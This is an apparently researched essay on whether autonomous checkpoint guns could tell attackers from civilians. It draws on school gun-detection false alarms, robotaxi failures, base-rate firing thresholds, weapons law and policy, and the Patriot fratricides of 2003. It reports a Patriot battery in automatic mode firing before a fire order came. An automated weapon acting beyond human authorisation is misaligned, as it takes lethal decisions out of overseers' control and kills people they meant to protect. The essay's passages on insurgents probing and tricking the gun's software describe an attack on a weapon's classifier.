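Judging a person on foot is a different task for a machine, because the evidence may be a small object in his hand. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside with a bag of crisps. Omnilert, software that searches images from the school's security cameras for guns, raised an alert, and police officers arrived and drew their guns on him.

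In the usual account, the software mistook the crisp bag for a gun, and the company blamed the lighting and other problems with the image. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found instead that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert. His hand was near his hip, with something sticking out slightly beyond the fingers. On either account, the software responded to a shape that a gun shares with many harmless things, and the soldiers who shot a man holding a potato had made much the same mistake.

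Trained staff quickly caught the error, but other people then acted on it. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7.04 pm and that three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it by 7.06. The principal, who had opened the alert and enlarged the picture, did not notice the cancellation and reported a possible gun at 7.17. The first officer arrived six minutes later. The review took up to two minutes, about 20 times as long as a gunner has when a car is six seconds away.

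Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. Some of the rest may have involved real guns that someone was allowed to carry, but the great majority were presumably false alarms. The software is more accurate than this suggests. It scans images from 9,500 cameras, so if it sent 3,000 alerts in two years, each camera triggered one about every six years on average. It rarely mistakes something else for a gun, but real guns in schools are so rare that nearly every alert is still a false alarm.

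An alert at a school starts a review. If the same classifier were connected to a weapon, the false alarms would be the shootings.

### Robotaxis and the police

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and they have repeatedly mishandled police and emergency scenes. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into emergency scenes and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The head of the agency called this a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The letter shows that the problem recurs, but it did not identify the incidents, so it can't be used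 to estimate how often they happen.

The best-known incident may be the least informative, because a human driver might well have done the same as the machine. In late November 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi took a passenger through the scene of an armed-police operation in Los Angeles, where officers were arresting someone after chasing a stolen vehicle. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) reports that the police had not yet closed the intersection and that, according to Waymo, other cars were using the same road.

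Waymo's trouble with school buses comes closer to the checkpoint problem, because the sensors detected what they needed to but the software misinterpreted it. Cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, then drove on while the lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses. According to company recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could calculate that the waiting car was in the bus's way and move the car to clear it. In effect, the software relied on a wrong assumption about what the bus driver wanted. Waymo sent out a correction, but most of the violations the regulator has since looked into came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual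 Traffic Control* (2026).

The same article describes a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car followed his directions until something briefly blocked its view of him. The recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped, so this one apparently moved off. Like Uber's car eight years earlier, it seems to have discarded information that was still true when its sensor reading changed. An autonomous gun might similarly lose track of a driver's raised hands when a bus passes in front of him.

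Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company had already recalled its cars in June for driving into construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways while it works on a remedy.

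In another incident that Rivers describes, police officers were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo car tried to overtake them, going briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it. To a gunner in Baghdad, a car driving around a roadblock on the shoulder would have looked like a car bomb. The Waymo moved in this threatening way even though it had no driver and nobody intended an attack.

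Automating a gun at a fixed checkpoint would be easier in some ways than automating a taxi. The gun's sensors would cover the same stretch of road every day, and engineers could place the lights, barriers and lines to suit them. But robotaxis rarely encounter flares, officers' hand signals or closed lanes, and Waymo can respond to failures in those situations by keeping its cars away. A checkpoint gun couldn't be kept away from such situations, because it would be there to interpret strange behaviour near armed men.

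### What machines already do better

Waymo's overall record is very good. Rivers reports that the company says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. According to a statement to ABC News, their rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is a twelfth of the human rate. The cars look in every direction at once, don't get tired or drunk, and measure distance and speed instead of guessing.

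Most of these strengths would carry over to a checkpoint. Hard braking slows a car by half a metre per second in less than a tenth of a second. If its radar could measure a change that small, the gun would have detected almost immediately whether Yasser Salihee was braking when Staff Sergeant Romero shot him. It wouldn't have needed to understand anything about Salihee to do this. Several of the drivers in the investigated shootings were, by some accounts, already slowing down. A machine that only measured deceleration and held fire on any car that was going to stop in time might have spared them.

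It would not have spared the driver who turned his headlights off and on, or the man with very poor eyesight. To spare them, a gunner or machine has to come up with an innocent explanation for a car that isn't slowing. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, may help. Such a model could generate the explanation that the sun is low behind the post, or that a car with a coffin on its roof probably belongs to mourners. In 2012 Sharkey said robots lacked this kind of common sense, which is no longer safe to assume. But an explanation can be plausible without being likely. An attacker can also put a coffin on his roof, so someone would still have to measure how often the model's explanations were right. A car at 60 km/h would also come 33 metres closer if the model took two seconds to answer.

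Ramos, the former Ranger, thinks the obstacle is more fundamental, because a computer only compares pixels with learned patterns. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." But a driverless car also only computes, and it still hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. How often a machine is right matters more than whether it understands what it sees. Ramos's stronger argument is that today's software works best with repeated situations and plenty of data, both of which ground combat lacks.

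Nobody appears to have published a test in which soldiers and software judged the same recorded approaches to a checkpoint, so false alarm rates are available only for simpler tasks.

### Few attacks to learn from

Classifiers learn from labelled examples. An army could collect as many examples of harmless drivers as it wanted by filming a busy checkpoint for a month, but examples of attacks are harder to get. The Iraq war logs record only 120 dead insurgents, and they are written reports, with no sensor recordings for software to learn from.

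A shortage of attacks makes it hard even to test a finished machine. If the machine misses a share p of all attackers, the chance that it catches every one of n attackers in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A machine that caught all of 30 recorded bombers could still miss one in ten. Showing that it missed no more than one in 100 would take about 300 recorded attacks without an error. The same formula applies to harmless drivers. If soldiers in Iraq hit someone in at most one in 750 of the vehicles they considered, as guessed earlier, a machine would have to let about 2,250 harmless vehicles pass without a wrongful shot to show that it was no worse, and a busy road carries that many in a day or two.

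Armies could stage attacks with actors or simulate them. This would help with physical signs, such as how a loaded car sits and accelerates, but much less with behaviour, because an actor isn't about to die and a simulated bomber does whatever the programmer thinks bombers do. Uber's designers also relied on their own idea of what pedestrians do.

Another approach is to train software only on harmless traffic and have it flag whatever looks unusual, which requires no recordings of attacks. But it would flag a funeral party or a man rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, and miss an attacker who is careful to drive like everyone else.

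Mistakes by driverless cars can also be corrected quickly. Waymo owns its cars, has recordings of their mistakes and can send a change to all 4,488 vehicles. It had finished the update on police hand signals two weeks before it filed the recall. An autonomous gun could send back recordings just as easily, but someone would then have to establish whether the person it shot was an attacker, and the units in Iraq often didn't try to do that.

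### Attackers who imitate civilians

An attacker would study an autonomous gun's software to learn how to get past it, which pedestrians don't do with driverless cars. He could send harmless cars past the checkpoint at different speeds, see which ones drew a warning, and copy the ones that didn't.

Any clue becomes less useful once attackers know about it. In the first section's example, counting occupants spared 60 harmless cars without letting more bombs through, but only because every bomber was alone. If three of the nine bombers whom the gunner stopped had put a second person or a dummy in the passenger seat, the same rule would have stopped six bombs and missed four. To stop those three, the gun would have to fire on cars with more than one occupant again, including cars carrying families.

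A trick that fools one soldier may fail on the next, but a trick that fools an autonomous gun will work on every gun running the same software until someone notices and changes the software. Several bombs might go off on the same morning before anyone notices.

The clues that stay useful longest are those an attacker can't fake without giving up an advantage. He can easily put a dummy in the car or lift his foot off the accelerator, but if he stops at a line 60 metres from the nearest person, he loses speed and surprise. If he then accelerates hard from a standstill, at 3 metres per second squared, he needs 6.3 seconds to reach the post, and his behaviour is much harder to explain innocently. Even this isn't proof, because a confused driver might take a soldier's wave as permission to drive on.

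This is a reason to put more effort into the stop line and the warnings than into software that reads faces or posture. It is also a reason to doubt good results from any test in which nobody tried to fool the machine.

### Soldiers' assumptions in the training data

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and the obvious labels are soldiers' past decisions. A machine that learns to predict when soldiers fired will learn their mistakes along with their skill. Suppose one car in 1,000 carries a bomb, regardless of who is inside, but soldiers treated 10 per cent of cars full of young men as threats and 2 per cent of all others. Software trained on those decisions would rate the young men five times as dangerous, and it would score very well in a test that used the same soldiers' decisions as the right answers.

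Soldiers' fear can also bias the training data. If soldiers flagged more cars in the days after a bombing because they were frightened, a machine trained on recordings from those days would learn to do the same, and would fire as a frightened soldier would even though it feels no fear.

Leaving age and sex out of the data doesn't solve this, since the type of car, the time of day and the number of passengers can stand in for them. In the Baltimore County case, The Banner reported, the inspector general found no sign of bias, reasoning that Omnilert ignores race and sex and looks only at moving objects. Allen is black, and his grandfather remains unconvinced. He has a point, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for instance if poor light makes dark-skinned hands harder to pick out. Settling the question would require comparing false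 alarm rates between groups of students.

It would be much better to label each car by what was in it than by what a soldier thought. The war logs can't provide such labels reliably, but a checkpoint that searched every vehicle could. Within weeks it would have labels for thousands of harmless drivers, including the ones who had braked late or looked nervous, and the software could learn that nearly all nervous drivers are harmless. It would collect hardly any labels for attackers, because they seldom submit to a search.

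## How sure must the machine be before it fires, and who decides?

When attackers are rare, even excellent software is wrong about most of the cars it flags. So someone has to decide how likely an attack must be before the gun fires.

### A thousand false alarms

As an invented example, suppose 1,000,000 vehicles approach an army's checkpoints and ten of them carry bombs. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

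real alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The software classifies 99.9 per cent of vehicles correctly, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. If a gun fired on every flagged car and killed two people in each harmless one, it would kill 2,000 civilians while stopping ten bombs. If each bomb would have killed five people, the gun would have saved 50.

Attackers may be more common than that. If the 120 insurgents in the Iraq war logs were the only attackers among the 2.2 million vehicles guessed at earlier, about one vehicle in 18,000 held an attacker. About one in 20 of the same classifier's alarms would then be correct.

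A second check can eliminate most false alarms if it is independent of the first, meaning that a harmless car the first check wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless car to be flagged by the second. If the second check is as good as the first, it clears all but one of the 1,000 harmless cars and still catches nearly all the bombers. That leaves about 11 alarms, 91 per cent of them real.

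Real checks are rarely that independent. If both use cameras, the same glare may cause errors in both. If the second check also flags half the harmless cars that the first wrongly flagged, 500 false alarms remain, and only 2 per cent of the alarms are real.

A siren would be more independent, because it tests how the driver reacts rather than how his car looks. If 90 per cent of harmless drivers and 10 per cent of attackers brake in response, as assumed earlier, sounding it at every flagged car leaves nine bombers and 100 harmless drivers still flagged, so about 8 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. The true figure would probably be lower, since a driver with bad brakes is more likely both to set off the first alarm and to fail to slow down for the siren. The check also takes two of the few seconds available.

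A soldier could do the second check instead. But if he sees 100 false alarms for every real one, he may start dismissing them all, which is the opposite of automation bias and just as dangerous.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an approaching car is attacking. Let F be the number of people who die if the gun fires on a harmless car, and M the number who die if an attacker gets through. Firing then costs (1 − p)F lives on average, and holding fire costs pM. Firing costs fewer lives when

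(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M)

If shooting at a harmless car kills two people, F is 2, and the threshold depends on how many people a bomb at the post would kill.

| Who is near the gun | M | Firing threshold | After one alarm (p = 1%) | After two independent alarms (p = 91%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.1 | 95% | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Five soldiers | 5 | 29% | Hold fire | Fire |
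| A crowd of 20 | 20 | 9% | Hold fire | Fire |

How sure the machine must be before it fires therefore depends on how many people are near it. With almost nobody at risk, it can wait until it is nearly certain that a car is a threat. With a crowd behind it, it should fire on a car that is 90 per cent likely to be harmless, if the only aim is to save as many lives as possible. This is a difficulty for Arkin's case, because checkpoints create queues and so put a crowd near the machine.

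The formula also works for a person. The gunner in the first section's example, whose threshold was 5 per cent, shot at 91 harmless cars and let one bomb through, which comes to 187 deaths with these numbers. With five soldiers at the post and a threshold of 29 per cent, he would not have fired at all, since none of the cars looked that dangerous. All ten bombs would have exploded and killed 50 people. That is far fewer deaths, but it's hard to imagine an army giving its gunners a rule that lets every bomber through.

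### What the formula leaves out

The machine can hold fire for a moment without letting an attacker through, because it can reassess a moment later. While a car is 100 metres away and the gun could still stop it at 80, waiting adds almost no risk, and the machine should keep watching and warning. The thresholds in the table apply only at the last point where a shot would still stop the car in time. A frightened gunner may act as though he has reached that point when he still has three seconds left.

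The formula also applies only if shooting an attacker prevents every death from the attack. If it prevents only half, because the car rolls on or the bomb goes off anyway, the threshold with five soldiers nearby rises from 29 to 44 per cent. The threshold rises further if F includes bystanders hit by stray bullets.

A robot standing alone usually guards somebody. If a bomber can drive past it to the soldiers behind, M must include those soldiers, and the threshold is no longer 95 per cent. The robot can wait to fire only if something else, such as a concrete barrier, would stop the car. And if attackers learn that the gun rarely fires, more of them may come.

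The most dangerous assumption may be that the software's estimate of p is right. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless approaches, and it rates a car as 95 per cent likely to be attacking. Those odds of 19 to 1 hold only on a road where half the cars are attacking. Where one car in 100,000 is attacking, the same evidence gives odds of about 19 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.02 per cent. A gun that used the uncorrected estimate would fire on harmless cars while appearing to meet the strictest threshold in the table. Engineers can correct for the base rate if they know it, but it differs from road to road and nobody has measured it.

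Finally, the formula treats all deaths as equally bad. Many people think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to stop someone else from killing one. If an officer considered it three times as bad, the threshold with five soldiers nearby would rise to 55 per cent.

### Caution and fear as settings

An officer can also weight the deaths the other way, counting each of his five soldiers as equal to ten drivers. This in effect replaces M = 5 with M = 50 and lowers the threshold to 4 per cent. The gun then fires as readily as a very frightened gunner would, even though it feels no fear. One can also work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. A gunner who protects five comrades and fires at 5 per cent acts as if each comrade's life were worth 7.6 drivers' lives.

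Commanders have strong incentives to choose low thresholds. If a bomb gets through, it kills soldiers the commander knows, and his superiors will want to know why the gun didn't fire. If the gun kills a harmless driver, he may face only an investigation that finds no broken rule, as happened after most of the shootings in the army files. Commanders have already given orders that lowered soldiers' thresholds, as they did before the patrol near Kalsu shot the sleeping truck driver.

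Commanders can also raise the threshold for firing, as McChrystal tried to do in Afghanistan. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic found that officers strongly influence how their troops apply the rule on hostile intent and can encourage restraint.

After a bombing, an officer may be right to expect more attacks. That is a reason to raise p, but not to lower the threshold. Suppose the share of bombers on a road rises tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The chance of an attack after a single alarm then rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and a gun protecting five soldiers should still not fire. If the officer also cuts the threshold to 4 per cent, he has counted the bombing twice, and the gun will shoot at about ten harmless cars for every bomber.

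An explicit threshold has a great advantage over a soldier's nerves because other people can check it. After a shooting, investigators could look up the threshold and the probability the software assigned to the car, without having to rely on what a gunner remembered feeling. The clinic notes that US Army guidance from 2012 calls for in-depth investigations that don't simply defer to what troops decided in the field. But an army would have good reason to keep its thresholds secret from attackers, and the public might never learn that an officer had changed one.

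Somebody also has to settle questions that the rules of engagement leave open, such as what counts as "imminent". A programmer has to define it with a distance, a number of seconds and a probability, and if no officer chooses these values, an engineer at the manufacturer will.

Cheap machines might also lead armies to set up more checkpoints. Danger to soldiers may now be one reason commanders don't put checkpoints on roads where bombers have struck before. Suppose an army has 100 posts and the gunner at each wrongly shoots two cars a year. Machines that halve the rate would reduce the yearly total from 200 cars to 100. If the army then triples the number of posts because it no longer has to risk a gunner at each one, the total rises to 300.

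Armies might set up more checkpoints if machines did the shooting, and that could kill more civilians overall, though this is speculation about how armies would behave. A working checkpoint still needs people to search cars, which limits how many an army can run. The risk is greater with a gun that only closes a road, since it needs no searchers. Extra posts might also stop some bombs. A comparison of error rates per car would miss the effect of adding checkpoints, so anyone judging the machines should also count total deaths.

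### Doubt in the law of war

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The United States never ratified it, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Neither text specifies how much doubt rules out firing. But a rule that protects people in cases of doubt can hardly allow a gun to fire on someone who is 90 per cent likely to be a civilian, as the formula recommends when a crowd of 20 is at risk. Even the 29 per cent threshold for five soldiers means firing on people who are probably harmless. At a busy post, the threshold that results in the fewest deaths therefore appears to conflict with the presumption. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the presumption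 applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

The protocol also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also give a warning if circumstances permit. What is feasible depends partly on the danger. A soldier with six seconds to decide can't verify much, but a robot with no soldiers nearby can let the car come closer. An army that owned such a robot might therefore have a legal duty to make it wait, and could no longer excuse a hasty shot by citing the risk to the gunner.

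Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that existing law can cope with autonomous weapons at all. He argues that the duty of precaution requires predicting and explaining a weapon's choices in advance, and that nobody can fully do this for machine-learning systems. He also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban unpredictable systems outright. This objection seems too broad for a gun on one stretch of road. A commander can't predict exactly what a nervous private will do either, and the commander could learn the gun's error rate from enough tests.

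His other objection is harder to answer. The law treats each attack as the result of a particular decision. If the decision at a checkpoint is to fire, no human makes it. If it is to switch on the gun, the officer who does so has to verify targets that won't appear for hours, when all he can judge is the gun, the road and the settings.

### Can a machine act in self-defence?

Soldiers at checkpoints mostly justify firing as self-defence against perceived hostile intent, so they don't first have to establish that the driver is a combatant. This makes it much easier to justify shooting in doubtful cases, and an army would presumably want the same latitude for its machines.

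A robot has no life to defend, but the US rules also let soldiers fire to protect other people, so a gun guarding five soldiers could fire whenever any of them lawfully could. If the gun stands alone, it protects only itself. The rules can also cover property, but then a driver who may only have bad brakes would die to save a piece of equipment. Firing that readily would also defeat the purpose of the machine, which was supposed to be justified by its ability to wait.

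The standard of reasonableness, which takes account of a soldier's split-second decision, is harder to apply to the officer who sets the machine's firing threshold. He chooses it perhaps weeks before anyone dies and has time to take advice and look at test results, so he has a much weaker claim to allowances for panic.

A gunner can honestly believe that a particular driver is a bomber, but an officer who lets a gun fire whenever the chance of an attack reaches 29 per cent knows beforehand that many of the people it shoots will be harmless. It is also unclear whether he could call their deaths collateral damage, because the law on collateral damage concerns civilians who die when an army attacks a legitimate target, and here the harmless driver is the target.

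Punishing anyone would be difficult too. International criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills people unforeseeably. He writes that one drone's operators chose "a target category, not a victim." The officer at the checkpoint would be in a similar position, except that he could foresee roughly how many harmless drivers would die. Prosecutors might have a better case for recklessness than for murder, but they would need to charge a crime that requires only recklessness.

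### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest revision known to be in force, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers autonomous functions on remotely operated platforms. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

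The required judgment need not include approving each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says it need not involve manual control of the weapon. The service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no fixed level of judgment suits every case. An officer who chose a checkpoint gun's position, operating hours and firing threshold could therefore argue that he had exercised his judgment before any car arrived.

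Senior officials are supposed to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before an army fields them. But they can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), and they could easily see a series of deadly car bombings as such a need. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

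Some defensive weapons are exempt. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), these include operator-supervised weapons that defend installations against sudden attacks by firing on "materiel", meaning equipment. A car bomb is a sudden attack, but it has a driver, and a gun that aimed at him would seem to fall outside the exemption. An army might argue that a gun aimed only at engines is exempt, though shots at an engine can still kill the driver, as they did in Iraq.

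In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even if something else fires the shot. That definition could cover a checkpoint system that marks cars as threats for a soldier to fire on. Including such a system would be sensible, given the danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily.

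A week after the president's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards the revised policy would keep. The 2023 version requires tests, limits on where a weapon operates, a way to shut it off and resistance to enemy manipulation. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials hurrying to meet the deadline. Gallego feared that rushed weapons would be easier to manipulate, and that an adversary might make them kill civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. Insurgents could do this at a checkpoint without hacking. If they learned which behaviour the gun treated as an attack, they could trick a harmless driver into it, for example by telling him that the post was closed and he should drive straight through.

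A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the review process and the human judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would also have to keep records of how it selected its targets, which would let investigators see why it fired.

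The draft would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses included cases where a gun almost fired on a harmless car, the army would have records of the encounters that the war logs left out. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigns the job of testing weapons against enemies who adapt to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee's text will become law only if it is kept in the final bill.

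### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a session of government experts that ended in March 2026, several states pressed for a binding rule requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). That wording could rule out a checkpoint gun that fires unsupervised, or allow it if a commander's settings count as control. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the experts' latest report for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build such weapons. Under that text, an engineer who chose a gun's default firing threshold would not answer for it.

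The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more* (2026).

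António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so either country could also block a binding text in 2028.

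## How have weapons that choose their own targets performed?

There is no public record of an autonomous weapon guarding a checkpoint that civilians pass through. The nearest known case is the turret on Shuhada Street in Hebron, which an operator fires by remote control. It can shoot stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). An army spokesman quoted in VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* said the turret's trial did not include live gunfire. Michal Mor, the head of the turret's maker, Smart Shooter, said a person always decides on the target, according to Ynetnews' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*.

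Armies have been more willing to automate guns that shoot at drones than guns that shoot at people. Ayobami (2026) reported in *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* that Ukraine now uses AI-enabled guns against fast Russian drones. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that the US Marines have chosen a robotic gun for the same job, though it can also track people. When such a gun mistakes a bird for a drone, it mostly wastes ammunition. In ground combat, the Ukrainian armed robot that held a front-line position for 45 days was remotely controlled, according to Amir's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026).

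Evidence on how autonomous weapons perform therefore has to come from other settings: a fortified border, air defence and drone attacks.

### The Korean sentry guns

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun, for the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes its cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that spots a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. The system can issue a spoken warning and recognise surrender when an intruder drops his weapon and raises his hands, and its machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Samsung promoted it with an argument close to Arkin's: company spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots don't get lazy and "won't have any fear" of attackers (quoted in Stilwell, *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*).

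Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a person's approval. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team said a human "should" make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green infers from the word "should", which is weak evidence, that the robot could make that decision. He also cites a report for the US Office of Naval Research that describes an automatic mode. Samsung denied that there was one, and Huh said the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure, and suspects that neither Samsung nor South Korea could risk admitting to an automatic mode. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) gives an account closer to Samsung's, in which the gun reportedly only alerts an operator, who speaks to the intruder and decides whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needs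 at least two people, an operator and a commander.

Sources disagree on whether South Korea deployed the gun in the DMZ. Velez-Green writes that South Korea reportedly tested it there in 2010 and had several in operation by 2015. SIPRI found that South Korea had never fielded it there, because the 1953 armistice bans such weapons from the zone, and that the gun had already been retired. South Korea also tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq. Those trials would be the most useful for judging a checkpoint gun, but no results appear to be public. In an earlier Korean test, the sensors could not reliably detect people crossing, so after a year the army halted its plan to replace guards along parts of the DMZ, according to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008).

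The engineers avoided the problem of telling soldiers from civilians by programming the SGR-A1 to treat anyone in the DMZ as an enemy. Velez-Green defends this by arguing that the zone contains no civilians and that most North Korean refugees escape through China. He accepts that the same setting would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where hardly anyone who crosses is a military threat. A checkpoint is much more like that border than like the DMZ. The assumption is not quite safe even in the DMZ, because the sensors in the failed test were supposed to detect refugees as well as troops.

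A weapon that could recognise surrender would help some people on foot but would do little for a driver, who needs his hands to steer and whose window glass hides him from a thermal camera.

Another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, definitely has an automatic mode. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to detect, question, warn and shoot people on its own. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added a setting in which an operator has to unlock the gun with a password and then fire it himself. DODAAM said every user had chosen that setting. The gun guards air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, among other places. A few people have entered the prohibited zones around exported guns, according to StrategyPage (2020), but it is unclear whether any of the guns has ever shot anybody in automatic mode.

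The Super aEgis II provides some of the little evidence on Arkin's last premise, that the people who deploy an autonomous gun will set it to wait before firing. Its buyers did not trust it to apply any firing threshold, however high, even around air bases, where far fewer strangers turn up than at a checkpoint.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks approaching aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and it can fire automatically or when its crew approves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

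In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry partly blamed the computer's criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq.

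The crew's one independent check was identification friend or foe, a coded radio query that allied aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, and the supposed missile seemed to be heading for them. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

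The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. That supports Arkin's argument about patience, because a battery with nobody near its radar could have waited, at the risk of losing some equipment. But the computer had already misclassified the aircraft as a missile, an error that fear did not cause.

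On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot computers misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Two Patriot missiles hit it and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had received an order to ready their launchers, but not yet to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

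John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the errors, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights in the same period. Measured against those flights, the rate of wrongful shootings looks tiny:

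2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 1 in 20,000

Many of the flights never came near a Patriot, so the error rate among aircraft that did was higher. Still, the figures show the problem described in the last section occurring in a real weapon: when attackers are rare, a large share of alarms are false.

The Tornado case resembles a checkpoint in that something approaches fast, the defenders may be its target, and they treat a failure to respond as a sign of hostility. The Tornado's silent transponder is like a car's failed brakes, a fault that can be mistaken for hostile intent.

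| | Patriot battery | Gun at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About a minute for the Tornado | About six seconds for a car at 60 km/h first seen at 100 metres |
| Test of intent or identity | A coded radio query | Lights, sirens and warning shots |
| Innocent reason for failing it | Broken or wrongly set equipment | Bad brakes, bad eyesight, a misunderstood signal |
| Physical difference between attacker and friend | A missile usually flies differently from an aircraft | A car bomb may drive exactly like any other car |
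| Who else could identify the target | Air controllers who know the flight plans | Usually nobody |

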